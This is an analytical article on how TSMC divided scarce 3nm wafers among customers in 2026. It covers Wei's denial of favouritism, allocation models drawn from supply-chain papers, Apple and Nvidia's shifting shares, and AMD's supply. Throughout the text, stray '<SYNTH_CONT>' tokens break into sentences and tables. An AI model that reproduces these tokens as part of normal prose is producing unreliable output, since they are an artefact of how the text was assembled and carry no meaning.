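Accelerators need memory as well as 3nm wafers, and in March Chiam and colleagues expected memory to be the next constraint. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio was heading towards four with the generation that Rubin uses. Memory makers also had less reason to switch production to high-bandwidth memory, because ordinary memory had become about as profitable.

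In the 25% phone scenario, the extra 0.7 million Rubins would need about 200 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, at 288 gigabytes each. From the figures Chiam and colleagues give, that is nearly 5% of all the high-bandwidth memory that customers wanted in 2026. Customers could possibly get that much, but they would have to find it in a market that was already short.

Expensive memory could also reduce demand for 3nm chips by raising the price of phones. Phone makers had placed orders expecting sales to grow slightly in 2026, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would fall by more than 10%, which would free some wafers. TSMC was less worried. Wei said in January that buyers of expensive phones, which contain most of TSMC's phone chips, care less about memory prices, and in April that high-end phones were still doing well despite a somewhat softer market.

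According to TSMC, electricity for data centres was a lesser problem. Wei said in January that cloud companies had told him they began planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. He had an interest in believing them, since TSMC was about to spend more than US$50 billion on new capacity. By July, TSMC was checking the progress of its customers' data centres so that its chips would not end up in storage.

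Packaging limited chip supply more than Chiam and colleagues had suggested in March, when they saw the shortage easing. Wei called it "very tight also" in April, and in July he said it was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's competing method, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers. Both accounts may have been right at the time. As 3nm output rose during the year, more dies needed packaging, and the lines that TSMC had sized for fewer wafers could have filled up again.

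The change affected how much TSMC could gain by moving wafers from phones to AI. In March, when wafers were the main bottleneck, each wafer moved to AI could become finished accelerators fairly easily, provided there was enough memory. By July, extra accelerator dies might have had to wait for packaging. TSMC would then have had less reason to take 3nm wafers from phone makers, unless the wafers were for server processors that don't need CoWoS or for customers who had arranged packaging elsewhere.

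## TSMC's reply that it has no favourites

TSMC has never published a rule for dividing scarce 3nm wafers among its customers. On its results call of 16 April 2026, three weeks after DigiTimes reported that "core clients" had priority, chairman Wei said that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers".

The sentence was part of Wei's prepared remarks, so TSMC had decided to address the matter before analysts could ask. It closed a passage about three new 3nm fabs and the company's efforts to get more wafers from existing ones. Just before it, Wei promised the greatest possible support to "all our customers across all platforms". TSMC uses "platforms" to mean end markets such as phones, high-performance computing and cars. He didn't mention DigiTimes or name a customer. None of the eight analysts who spoke on the call asked how TSMC divides its wafers, so Wei didn't have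 to explain what he meant. DigiTimes covered the denial the same day in Chen's *TSMC chairman C.C. Wei denies customer favoritism regarding tight 1Q26 capacity*.

### Why TSMC would want to be neutral

Many of TSMC's customers compete with each other. Nvidia and AMD both sell accelerators, and Qualcomm and MediaTek both sell phone processors. Some customers also compete with TSMC itself, including Intel and Tesla, according to Wei in April. Tesla counted as a competitor because its chief executive, Elon Musk, had announced a chip factory project called Terafab.

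All of these companies have to trust TSMC with their secrets. They hand over finished designs, and they share their plans so early that TSMC has "a very good idea" of their products for several years ahead, as Wei said on its July call. AMD could hardly do this if it thought TSMC would use a shortage to help Nvidia. On both calls, Wei named customer trust as one of the fundamentals of the foundry business, along with technology and manufacturing.

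TSMC also has reason to keep its smaller customers in business. If it served only the largest, it would depend on a few buyers strong enough to demand lower prices. Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, suggested in July that the top five customers accounted for a larger share of TSMC's business than ever. Wei said this didn't concern him, because many new companies were entering AI and some customers were growing very fast. He added that TSMC, unlike some of its customers, doesn't finance or invest in the companies that buy the finished chips. It therefore has no such stake in which AI company wins.

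Trust restrains TSMC more when customers can leave. In 2026 they had few alternatives, since only Samsung and Intel had comparable processes and a move would take years. In October, Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* cited supply chain sources who thought TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power. TSMC could probably favour some customers for a year without losing the others. Doing so would be riskier with later nodes, because customers were already choosing where to make their chips for the end of the decade. On the April call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that tight capacity was the main reason some customers were going elsewhere. Wei didn't dispute this and replied that there was no shortcut to building new fabs.

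Wei's denial deserves some weight because he was speaking to investors in a company with shares listed in New York, and a plainly false statement to them could bring legal trouble. But he would have wanted to deny favouritism whether or not it was happening, and "favorites" is vague enough that TSMC could treat its customers very differently without making his statement false.

### What TSMC said about allocation later in the year

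Wei didn't repeat the denial in his prepared remarks in July or October. In July he again promised to support all customers, in nearly the same words as in April. In October, according to 张's transcript, he said that TSMC had no wish to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get. He may have left out the denial only because the March story was no longer getting much attention.

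In July, Wei came closer to describing how TSMC divides its wafers. He told Laura Chen of Citigroup that TSMC was working with customers to "allocate the wafer, the supply to balance the CPU, GPU, XPU's ratio". CPUs are general-purpose processors, GPUs are the kind of accelerator that Nvidia and AMD sell, and XPU usually refers to custom AI chips.

The remark could describe talks with one customer at a time. Nvidia, for example, needs Vera processors to go with its Rubin GPUs, so TSMC would have little reason to supply only the GPUs. But Wei may also have meant a balance across customers. An AMD server processor and a Google TPU can go into the same company's data centres, and TSMC might hold back wafers for one so that the other doesn't run short. It would then be dividing wafers between companies based on what it thinks data centres need, which has little to do with loyalty but is arguably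 a form of picking and choosing.

### What the denial rules out

When customers order more wafers than TSMC can make, "no favourites" could mean that the company cuts every order by the same percentage. It could also mean that TSMC applies one rule to everybody, even if the rule leaves some customers much better off. The weakest meaning is that managers don't use their discretion to help companies they prefer.

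Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers, but three customers order a total of 150. Customer A orders 70 and bought 50 last year. Customer B orders 40 and bought 30 last year. Customer C orders 40 and has never bought any before.

If the foundry cuts every order by the same percentage, each customer gets two-thirds of what it ordered. It could instead start by giving A and B the 50 and 30 wafers they bought last year. That leaves 20 wafers, and unmet orders of 20 for A, 10 for B and 40 for C. If the foundry shares out the 20 in proportion to those unmet orders, C gets 40/70, or 11.4 wafers. It could also give all 20 to A because its managers prefer A.

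| How the foundry divides 100 wafers | A (orders 70) | B (orders 40) | C (orders 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal percentage cuts | 46.7 (67%) | 26.7 (67%) | 26.7 (67%) |
| Past volume first, rest by unmet orders | 55.7 (80%) | 32.9 (82%) | 11.4 (29%) |
| Past volume first, rest to A by choice | 70 (100%) | 30 (75%) | 0 (0%) |

The percentages show how much of its order each customer receives. Wei's denial clearly rules out the last row. It probably doesn't rule out the middle one, where the foundry applies the same formula to all three customers and C still gets less than a third of what it asked for. Such a formula would be enough to produce what the design houses described to DigiTimes, even if nobody at TSMC preferred one company to another. TSMC has never said that it cuts all orders equally.

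The middle row would be the same if 50 and 30 were the wafers that A and B reserved two years ago instead of the wafers they bought last year. Honouring bookings and rewarding loyalty lead to different results only when an old customer books late or a newcomer books early. If C had reserved 30 wafers and B none, C would get 32.9 and B 11.4, the reverse of their shares in the table. A well-documented case like this at TSMC would help settle the argument, but bookings are confidential.

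In 2026 TSMC was converting 5nm machines to 3nm and getting more out of its existing lines, which gave it wafers it hadn't expected to have. Earlier bookings and past volume wouldn't settle who got them, so TSMC must have had some other way of deciding. These wafers correspond to the last 20 in the example. Managers would have the most freedom to favour someone when allocating them, and no public document shows how TSMC shared them out.

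A foundry also chooses its own rule. If TSMC wanted to protect Apple, it could give priority to customers with the highest past volume and truthfully say that it applied the same rule to everyone. Cachon and Lariviere (1999) describe a similar problem with car makers in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*. They note that antitrust law is supposed to stop a supplier from favouring one dealer over another, but that allocation by past sales may give a large dealer a permanent advantage anyway.

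### Why customers might ask for too much

Equal percentage cuts reward exaggeration, though they seem the fairest of the three methods. If C doubles its order to 80 while the others stay honest, total orders rise to 190 and C gets 42.1 wafers, more than the 40 it wanted. A's allocation falls to 36.8 and B's to 21.1.

A and B can protect themselves by doubling their own orders. Orders then total 300 wafers, and each customer gets what it got when everyone was honest, but the apparent shortage has grown from 50 wafers to 200. A foundry that took the orders literally might build far too many factories.

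*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls this the rationing game. It is one of four causes the paper gives for the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the distortion grows from each company to its supplier. The other three are forecasting from recent demand, ordering in batches, and price changes. In the rationing game, orders drop when supply catches up, even if sales to the public are steady, because buyers no longer need to exaggerate.

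The rationing game describes TSMC customers' forecasts better than their firm orders. A customer that fears a shortage can add 20% to its forecast and lose little or nothing. Inflating a purchase order for 3nm wafers is much riskier. TSMC makes each wafer to one customer's design and can't sell it to anyone else, so it has a strong reason to hold the customer to the order. A customer that has prepaid for capacity also has money at risk. And a company can't place the same 3nm order with several suppliers and cancel the extras, as buyers of standard parts can.

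Wei was more charitable in July, when he spoke of truths that don't add up. He blamed the ambition that chief executives need, not exaggeration. A rule that removes the reward for exaggeration can't correct honest forecasts that overlap, so TSMC has to find out how much the final buyers can use.

For AI chips, TSMC tries to do that by asking the cloud companies. Wei said in April that it "double checks" demand with its customers' customers, and in July that it also looks at AI data centres' buildings, locations and racks. By October, according to 张's transcript, TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres. Wei said the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

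This should catch some double counting. If Nvidia and Broadcom each include the same planned data centre in their forecasts, its owner can tell TSMC how many chips of each kind it expects to install. But the cloud companies aren't neutral, because they want more chips too, and Google and Amazon also order chips of their own design. Cloud companies compete with one another as chip designers do, so their plans could also add up to more than the market needs. A finished data centre with power is better evidence than any of these forecasts, though TSMC can't tell from it whose chips will go inside.

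The checks might also affect how TSMC allocates wafers, although Wei described them as part of planning capacity. A start-up without a large cloud customer has no one else to confirm its forecast. If TSMC gave more wafers to customers whose demand it could confirm, the start-up would lose out to chip designers that had such a customer, even if the rule didn't mention size or loyalty.

### Allocation by past sales

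A supplier can also discourage exaggerated orders by giving less weight to current orders. In the worked example, when C doubles its order to 80, its allocation rises only from 11.4 to 14.5 wafers if the foundry puts past volume first, but from 26.7 to 42.1 under equal percentage cuts.

Car makers call this kind of rule turn-and-earn. In the simplest version, a dealer earns the right to one more car by selling ("turning") one. Lee and colleagues suggested that allocating by past sales could reduce the bullwhip effect. Cachon and Lariviere then built a model to study the rule's other effects.

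The model has one supplier, two identical buyers and two periods. Demand is low in the first period and may be high in the second. The supplier can't change its price or capacity. If capacity runs short in the second period, the supplier first reserves wafers (cars, in the original) for the buyer that sold more in the first period, up to the difference between the two buyers' sales. It then splits the rest equally. With 100 units and past sales of 50 and 30, the larger buyer can claim 60 units (20 plus half of the remaining 80) and the smaller can claim 40.

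Each buyer therefore wants to outsell the other while demand is low. Let L be the quantity each would normally buy when demand is low and H the quantity when it is high, K the supplier's capacity, and p the probability of high demand. If there is enough capacity in the low period but too little in the high one, and buyers can't store stock, each buys

L + p(2H − K)/4

in the first period, or half the capacity if that is less. The part in brackets is the shortage that high demand would bring. Suppose L is 20, H is 40, K is 60 and both buyers are sure that demand will rise. Each then buys 25 units in the first period instead of 20. Because both do it, neither gets ahead, and in the second period each receives 30, as it would have done anyway. The supplier has sold 10 more units in a slack period, and the buyers have given up some profit to defend their places. Cachon and Lariviere find that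 the companies as a group gain when capacity is moderately tight but lose when it is very tight.

Such a rule would be a commercial bargain in which customers keep buying during slumps, when an empty factory is expensive for TSMC, and get wafers in good years in return. But under the model, TSMC would have less reason to use the rule in a long shortage, because a supplier that is already selling everything it can make gains no extra sales by rewarding past purchases. Wei said in July that he expected very strong demand until probably 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip on the way.

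Some of the model's assumptions fit TSMC reasonably well. The company can't add much 3nm capacity within a year, and it doesn't raise prices enough to eliminate the excess demand. Other assumptions fit badly. The model's two buyers serve separate markets, like car dealers in Florida and Texas, while Nvidia and AMD compete for the same customers. Cachon and Lariviere expect competition to make buyers fight harder for supply, because any wafer one company gets is unavailable to its rival. The model also assumes that buyers are the same size and must accept the supplier's rule, but Apple and Nvidia are large enough to negotiate.

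*Capacity Allocation over a Long Horizon* (Lu and Lariviere, 2012) extends the model to an unlimited number of periods and assumes each buyer knows things about its own market that the supplier doesn't. Solving it numerically, Lu and Lariviere find that one buyer can take the lead and keep it, because the other can't sell more without more stock and can't get more stock without selling more. The leader gives up its advantage only when demand becomes so weak that defending it costs too much. They compare this with Toyota dealers in the American Midwest, who for years received fewer cars than dealers on the West Coast and caught up when a recession cut sales.

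A newcomer to 3nm could face the same trap. But in the model, the smaller buyer can catch up only after a deep slump across the whole market. In 2026, the market for cheaper phones weakened while demand for AI chips grew, so AI companies had a chance to overtake phone-chip makers at TSMC without a general slump. TSMC was also adding capacity, which neither model allows for, and a foundry can give new wafers to newcomers without taking any from existing customers.

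### Whether TSMC allocates by past sales

TSMC has never said that it uses turn-and-earn, and the result would depend on which purchases it counted. Lu and Lariviere describe how Pontiac allocated a new car, the Sunfire, according to each dealer's sales of the model it replaced, the Sunbird. Californian dealers had sold few Sunbirds, so Pontiac had trouble sending them more cars when the Sunfire became popular there. If TSMC counted only 3nm purchases, Nvidia would have had a similarly weak claim in 2026, because its main accelerators had used the 5nm family until Rubin. Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek would have had stronger claims. Nvidia would have ranked near the top only if TSMC counted purchases on every node, so Wccftech's account, in which loyalty puts both Apple and Nvidia first, depends on TSMC having done that.

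The behaviour of phone-chip makers is some evidence against a strict past-sales rule. Lu and Lariviere find that buyers under turn-and-earn keep ordering when sales are poor to protect their later allocations. Yet DigiTimes reported in April that MediaTek and Qualcomm had cut their orders for phone processors. They may have thought the slump too deep to justify keeping orders up, or they may have cared less about later 3nm allocations because their next flagship chips were moving to 2nm.

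TSMC's revenue also doesn't look like the result of a rule that customers could always keep what they had bought before. Under that rule, the shares of phones and HPC would change slowly unless phone-chip makers gave up wafers themselves. Yet HPC accounted for all of TSMC's net revenue growth between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers every node, not just 3nm, and cuts by phone-chip makers explain part of the shift.

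Early bookings by AI companies fit the figures better, since those companies had chosen 3nm years before. But TSMC's revenue grew much faster in 2026 than the company had forecast in January. Even allowing for higher prices, TSMC probably sold many wafers that it hadn't firmly promised to anyone at the start of the year, and most of the extra revenue came from HPC customers.

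## The view that AI revenue counts for more than loyalty

TSMC may have given the wafers that nobody had booked in advance to the customers who promised it the most business. Chiam and colleagues argued something close to this on 12 March, two weeks before DigiTimes reported that core clients came first. They call TSMC a "kingmaker" among the companies competing for 3nm wafers, and write that AI customers were receiving "clear priority over consumer electronics". Their explanation does not depend on how long a customer has bought from TSMC.

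### Why TSMC might put AI first

One argument for this view is that AI accelerators sell for more than phone chips because they have larger dies and need more complex packaging. But TSMC sells wafers, and a more expensive chip doesn't necessarily mean a more expensive wafer. At the trade press's figure of about US$20,000 per wafer, each die costs US$31 if the wafer holds 640 phone-sized dies and US$308 if it holds 65 accelerator dies, but TSMC earns the same from both wafers. An AI customer is worth more per wafer only if it pays a higher wafer price or also buys packaging.

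Wafer prices for individual customers are secret, but estimates of TSMC's packaging revenue are available. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, puts 2025 revenue from CoWoS, the packaging AI customers use, at US$8.4 billion in one passage and US$9.6 billion in another. It puts revenue from InFO, the packaging Apple buys, at a little over US$3.5 billion. AI customers therefore spend more on packaging. But packaging was also short by July 2026, so an extra accelerator wafer might have brought TSMC little extra packaging revenue.

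Growth is a stronger argument for this view. TSMC (2026) reported that HPC revenue rose by 48% in 2025 and smartphone revenue by 11%. It expected the gap to last, according to journalist Tim Culpan's Culpium article on the January 2026 results, *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*. TSMC forecast that revenue would grow by an average of 25% a year across the company in the five years to 2029, and by at least 55% a year for AI. At those rates, total revenue would triple and AI revenue would grow ninefold. Chiam and colleagues describe phones and PCs as saturated markets, with little room to sell more devices or put more silicon in each one.

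The argument that AI revenue counts for more than loyalty is mostly about future revenue, however. If TSMC can sell every 3nm wafer, moving one from Apple to faster-growing Nvidia at the same price adds nothing to that year's revenue. But an AI company that TSMC turned away might take its next design to Intel or Samsung, and TSMC would then miss out on revenue from that company's growth.

Chiam and colleagues also point to the AI labs' commitments to buy computing power, which let TSMC see demand several years ahead. Those commitments are mostly to cloud companies, not to TSMC, and they depend on the labs being able to pay. Apple gave TSMC similar foresight in the early 2020s, when, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance. Wei didn't treat AI demand as certain. Culpan quotes him saying in January that he was "very nervous" about the planned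 spending, and that carelessness would be "a big disaster for TSMC".

The evidence that TSMC chose AI over phones is weak. Chiam and colleagues infer the priority from their model of supply and demand, and in discussing 3nm they name no phone company whose order TSMC cut. They also expected phone makers to give up wafers themselves as expensive memory hurt sales. The wafer totals would look the same whether Qualcomm gave up wafers that Nvidia then bought or TSMC took them from Qualcomm.

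### Apple as the test case

Apple is a natural test of this view because it has bought from TSMC in large volumes since 2014. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that iPhones still account for 57% of its wafers, down from 74%. Apple's supply should have held up in 2026 if TSMC put long-standing customers first, whereas Apple should have lost supply to AI customers if TSMC put AI first.

Apple had a lot to lose. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that it took more than half the wafers at the launch of every TSMC node from 20nm until 2nm, and so paid for much of the work of raising yields. An older SemiAnalysis article, from when 5nm was new, describes what Apple got in return. Unlike other customers, Apple apparently didn't prepay for capacity. It also didn't seem to pay a charge when it cut its orders early in the year or raised them mid-year. TSMC also made 5nm wafers during the slow months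 and stocked them, which left more capacity for the busy season.

Culpan reported that this position had weakened. In his account, Wei visited Apple's headquarters in Cupertino in August 2025 and told its executives to accept the largest price rise in years. Culpan considered it worse news that Apple had to fight for capacity and that its designs were "no longer guaranteed a place" in TSMC's fabs.

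He cites unnamed sources, some of them in the supply chain, and quotes nobody from Apple or TSMC confirming the visit or the change. He doesn't write that Wei announced the end of guaranteed capacity at the meeting, though a quick reader could think he does. He also doesn't explain what the guarantee covered, when it ended or how many wafers Apple lost, and he never mentions 3nm. DigiTimes reported the same month that Apple was losing its preferential access, but the two reports may rely on the same sources.

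Apple may have lost flexibility more than basic supply. A customer that can raise its order mid-year at no cost is unlikely to run short of a popular product for long. DigiTimes reported in May that the 3nm shortage was limiting the supply of Macs, which is consistent with Apple having lost that option. This explanation is a guess, since Apple's orders are confidential.

### Nvidia overtakes Apple

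Culpan also wrote that Nvidia had probably been TSMC's largest customer in at least one or two quarters of 2025. TSMC's annual report, published a few weeks later, supports this and shows that the ranking of its largest customers changed for the whole year. Revenue is in billions of New Taiwan dollars.

| Customer | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer A | 352.3 | 12% | 727.0 | 19% | 106% |
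| Customer B | 624.3 | 22% | 645.2 | 17% | 3% |
| All others | 1,917.7 | 66% | 2,436.9 | 64% | 27% |
| Total | 2,894.3 | 100% | 3,809.1 | 100% | 32% |

Customer A is usually thought to be Nvidia. In support of this view, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company became TSMC's top customer, according to a Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum. Customer B seems to be Apple. TSMC's report for 2024 shows that its largest customer accounted for 23%, 25% and 22% of revenue in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the newsletter TechSoda takes that customer to be Apple.

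On this reading, Nvidia alone provided 41% of TSMC's growth in 2025 and Apple about 2%. But the figures don't suggest that TSMC held Apple back that year, because Apple's spending at TSMC grew at least as fast as its own product sales. That spending rose 3% in Taiwan dollars, or roughly 7% in US dollars because the Taiwan dollar rose during 2025. Culpan estimated that Apple's product sales were on track to grow by 3.6%. Some of the increase in spending may be due to higher prices.

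TSMC hasn't published customer shares for 2026. In August, IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a DigiTimes story, described Nvidia as the largest customer for TSMC's advanced processes. A month later, Chen's supply chain sources still named Nvidia and Apple together as dominant. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* cites a projection that the two would together make up 40% of TSMC's revenue, up from 36% in 2025.

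Nvidia has been a TSMC customer for much longer than Apple, as Culpan points out, so its rise isn't evidence that TSMC put revenue ahead of loyalty. Apple also hasn't always been loyal to TSMC. In 2015 it gave Samsung more than 60% of the orders for a chip generation that it split between Samsung and TSMC, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

Apple also does well if TSMC ranks customers by what they spend now. Only Nvidia and Apple each provided at least 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so this ranking would put Apple ahead of Google, Amazon and AMD. Apple falls behind those three only if TSMC weighs growth heavily.

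Culpan himself expects Apple to stay important for at least another decade. TSMC makes chips for Apple's products in at least a dozen fabs, while Nvidia's orders are concentrated at or near the newest nodes. That breadth would help TSMC if AI spending fell, and TSMC says in its annual report that the variety of its end markets keeps utilisation high. Many of those dozen fabs presumably run older processes, so Apple's orders there don't compete with Nvidia's for 3nm wafers. Those orders could still help Apple bargain, because it could move simple chips, such as power-management chips, to another foundry far more easily than an iPhone processor.

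### Who gets the newest process first

Apple's place on newer nodes also indicates its standing with TSMC, and the 2026 reports on it are mixed. In January, when 2nm was already in volume production, Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that Apple would take 48% of the 2nm family's wafers. That would be Apple's first share below half on a new node in a decade, though still very large for one customer.

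The Chinese technology site Leikeji reports that AMD brought 2nm products to market before Apple, although Apple had secured substantial 2nm capacity. Joseph Chen of DigiTimes reported in *Apple gives 2nm debut to Mac, not iPhone* (2026) that Apple introduced its first 2nm chip, the M6, in a Mac mini on 25 August. These dates are weak evidence of who had priority, because Apple normally launches new iPhones in September, and a company that needs chips for millions of phones on one day may start selling later than a rival that received far fewer wafers.

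Demand for 2nm was also rising. In late September, 董's *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* repeated a report by Taiwan's Economic Daily News that Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek had increased their 2nm bookings by 10% to 20%. Two of the five mainly make phone chips, so TSMC had at least not closed the node to phone chipmakers.

Several outlets expect Nvidia to be the first to use A16, TSMC's next process after the first versions of 2nm, for a generation of GPUs called Feynman. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tipped to be TSMC's first A16 customer, ahead of Apple* presents this as the end of a tradition, since Apple had been the first customer for each new node for more than a decade. In late November 2026, Maretycz made the point more bluntly in the headline of a Polish article, *Po raz pierwszy to nie Apple dostaje najnowszą technologię TSMC*, which says that for the first time, Apple isn't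 the one getting TSMC's newest technology.

This story has fewer original sources than the number of headlines suggests. Tom's Hardware and heise's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* both rely on Taiwan's Commercial Times. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be TSMC’s Only A16 Customer So Far* (2025) cites the South Korean outlet EBN News for the claims that Nvidia was the only A16 customer and that Apple hadn't begun talks. Chen and Strom's DigiTimes article, *Nvidia emerges as TSMC's first A16 customer*, also refers to other reports.

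Even if the story is right, Nvidia probably didn't move ahead of Apple, because Apple hasn't joined the queue for A16. A16 delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front and helps large chips that use a lot of power. It also takes extra design work, and in a report on a TSMC forum in Munich in November, 张 wrote that only AI companies currently need it.

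A16 is better evidence about how TSMC develops its technology. TSMC spent years developing a process that suits AI chips but offers phones little, which suggests AI customers influence its plans well before it divides any wafers. But TSMC's annual report describes A14, due in 2028, as optimised for phones as well as HPC and AI, and Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that developers of both kinds of chip plan to use it. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 67% of A14 wafers.

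That forecast needs some caution, because the same article overestimated Apple's recent position. It gave Apple 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and called it the largest customer, but Customer B turned out to be second, with 17%. SemiAnalysis's view of 3nm also seems to have changed quickly. In January it projected that Nvidia would pass Apple in 3nm wafers by the fourth quarter of 2027. By March, Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take 86% of 3nm output in 2027. That would leave at most 14% for Apple and every other maker of phone and PC chips, so Nvidia would almost certainly pass Apple well before the end of that year.

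### What revenue by platform can show

As official evidence for the view that AI comes first, people most readily cite TSMC's revenue by platform. The quarterly shares are more informative as dollar amounts, so they are given below in billions of US dollars, calculated from TSMC's total revenue and its rounded percentages.

| Quarter | HPC | Smartphones | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
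| Q4 2025 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 4.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 21.9 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 26.5 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 31.8 | 9.8 | 5.1 |

The smartphone share of revenue fell from 32% to 21% over this period, mostly because total revenue grew. If smartphone revenue had stayed at US$10.8 billion while total revenue grew to US$46.7 billion, the share would still have dropped to 23%. Only the remaining two percentage points reflect lower sales to phone companies, and those sales were rising again by the third quarter.

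Those lower sales don't show that TSMC turned phone companies away, since MediaTek and Qualcomm reportedly cut their own orders. Phone revenue also usually dips in the first half of the year, before Apple's autumn launch.

Growth in HPC also does not have to come from AI. TSMC counts Mac chips as HPC, so if Apple sold more Macs and fewer iPhones, these figures would show a shift from phones to HPC.

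TSMC could also sell Nvidia many more Blackwell chips, which don't use 3nm, and raise HPC revenue by billions of dollars without reallocating any 3nm wafers. Testing the view properly would require 3nm revenue broken down by platform, which TSMC doesn't publish.

### How to tell loyalty from revenue

The most useful comparison would be between a new AI customer and an old customer that mainly makes phone chips, if both asked for 3nm wafers at about the same time. If TSMC filled a larger share of the new customer's order, that would favour the view that AI revenue counts for more, while the opposite result would favour loyalty.

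For example, an AI start-up that got 800 of the 1,000 wafers it asked for would have done better than a longtime phone-chip customer that got 3,000 of 5,000.

Apple, an older customer, ran short of Macs in May, and in September Amazon, a newer AI customer, was reported to be getting more 3nm capacity. This is the closest thing to a public example of TSMC putting AI revenue ahead of loyalty. But Amazon had planned its 3nm accelerator long before, and nobody outside the companies knows when either customer asked for more wafers or whether Apple was still short in September.

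Price also complicates the comparison. If a phone company offered to match an AI company's price and still got fewer wafers, TSMC would be favouring AI for its growth. If the phone company got its wafers after raising its offer, TSMC would be allocating capacity mainly by price rather than by the kind of chip.

A customer that orders both phone and AI chips from TSMC could provide a cleaner test, because its history with the company is the same for both. MediaTek, an old phone-chip customer, also helps design AI chips for cloud companies. If TSMC filled MediaTek's AI orders and cut its phone orders, loyalty couldn't explain the difference. But MediaTek might well have asked for that split itself in a year of weak phone sales, in which case the split wouldn't show TSMC's preference.

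## What other customers received and how they adapted

Like MediaTek, AMD, Broadcom, Intel and Qualcomm had bought from TSMC for years, so their treatment could also help separate the effect of loyalty from that of AI revenue. Amazon and Tesla were newer to designing chips. The companies that discussed supply with investors in 2026 said that the market was tight and that they were looking for more supply. Accounts of TSMC refusing or cutting a particular customer come almost entirely from unnamed sources.

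### The halt to new 3nm projects

In January, TechNode reported, citing the Chinese trade site Jiwei, that TSMC had paused new 3nm projects because existing orders had taken up all the node's capacity. This is the most direct report of refusals, but it quotes nobody from TSMC. Its chipmaker sources thought that any capacity TSMC could add soon would fall short of the extra demand.

Whether the halt would have eased the 2026 shortage depends on what "new project" means. If it means a design that engineers have only just begun, turning it away in January 2026 would have saved almost no wafers that year. By Wei's timetable, such a chip would need volume production in 2028 or later, after TSMC's second Arizona fab had started making 3nm chips. The halt would have helped in 2026 only if it also covered finished designs about to enter production. That would have been much harsher, because those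 customers had already paid for most of the design work.

The report fits the milder reading better, because the customers TSMC reportedly steered towards 2nm were still in early planning. Such customers have done little of the design work, so they lose the least by switching.

The halt may have been brief or limited to some customers. In September, Chen linked Amazon's extra 3nm capacity to an increase in AI chip tape-outs at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). If those were 3nm designs, TSMC was still accepting some. But a chip that reaches tape-out in 2026 probably began a year or two earlier, so Amazon could have had its place before the halt. TSMC also had less reason to turn away early-stage designs after April, when Wei described plans for three more 3nm fabs.

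A full order book also didn't have to mean a lasting refusal, because customers can change their bookings. TechInsights, a chip research firm, judged in a February note, *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026), that customers had booked all 3nm capacity through 2026 and 2027. Two months later, DigiTimes reported that MediaTek and Qualcomm were cutting orders. A company that TSMC turned down in February might therefore have got capacity in May if its design was ready.

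### AMD

AMD has said more about its supply than most TSMC customers. On its first-quarter results call, chief executive Lisa Su said AMD was working with suppliers to "meaningfully increase our wafer and back end capacities" (AMD, 2026), where "back end" means packaging and testing. AI agents had pushed demand for server processors well above the company's plans, and Su was explaining how AMD would meet it.

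AMD's forecasts show how far off those plans were. In November 2025 it expected the server processor market to reach about US$60 billion a year by 2030. It raised that forecast to more than US$120 billion by the spring of 2026 and to about US$220 billion in August, as CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* reported. A company that booked wafers two years ahead based on the November forecast would run short even if TSMC honoured every booking.

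AMD seems to have obtained much of the supply it sought. It had expected third-quarter server processor sales to grow by more than 80% from a year earlier, and they more than doubled, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). AMD must have received more chips than it had expected, charged more for them, or both. By November it was also shipping its next AI accelerators and server processors, which Su had promised in the spring for the second half of the year.

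An analyst asked Su in November whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components. According to Kovar, Su replied that AMD was working with its suppliers on wafers, packaging, memory and other parts, and saw a good opportunity to increase supply. Su implied that AMD wanted more, but did not complain about TSMC.

Most of this evidence concerns AMD's general standing at TSMC more than 3nm specifically. AMD's new server processor, Venice, uses 2nm, as do the compute dies of its new accelerator, the MI455X. AMD announced in April 2025 that Venice had taped out on 2nm, so it chose that node long before the 2026 shortage. Of its older products, the MI350X accelerator and the denser versions of the Turin server processor use 3nm, while standard Turin processors use a 5nm-family process.

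By the third quarter, data centre products made up 64% of AMD's revenue, so AMD was itself largely an AI supplier. That is hard to reconcile with Zuhair's description of AMD in March as a company that got far less 3nm capacity than the AI sector.

AMD also kept selling older products. Su credited part of the first quarter's growth to the fourth-generation EPYC server processors, which have been on sale since 2022 and use the 5nm family. These chips bring in revenue without using 3nm wafers, but they do less computing per watt than newer ones, and the 5nm lines were also busy in 2026. Su attributed the sales to demand across many kinds of work, and she did not suggest that AMD kept selling the older chips because it lacked 3nm capacity.

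A weak PC market may have helped AMD as well. Its desktop processors and standard Turin server processors use the same small compute die, so AMD can send more of those dies to servers when PC sales slow. AMD hasn't said how many it moved.

### Intel's two kinds of shortage

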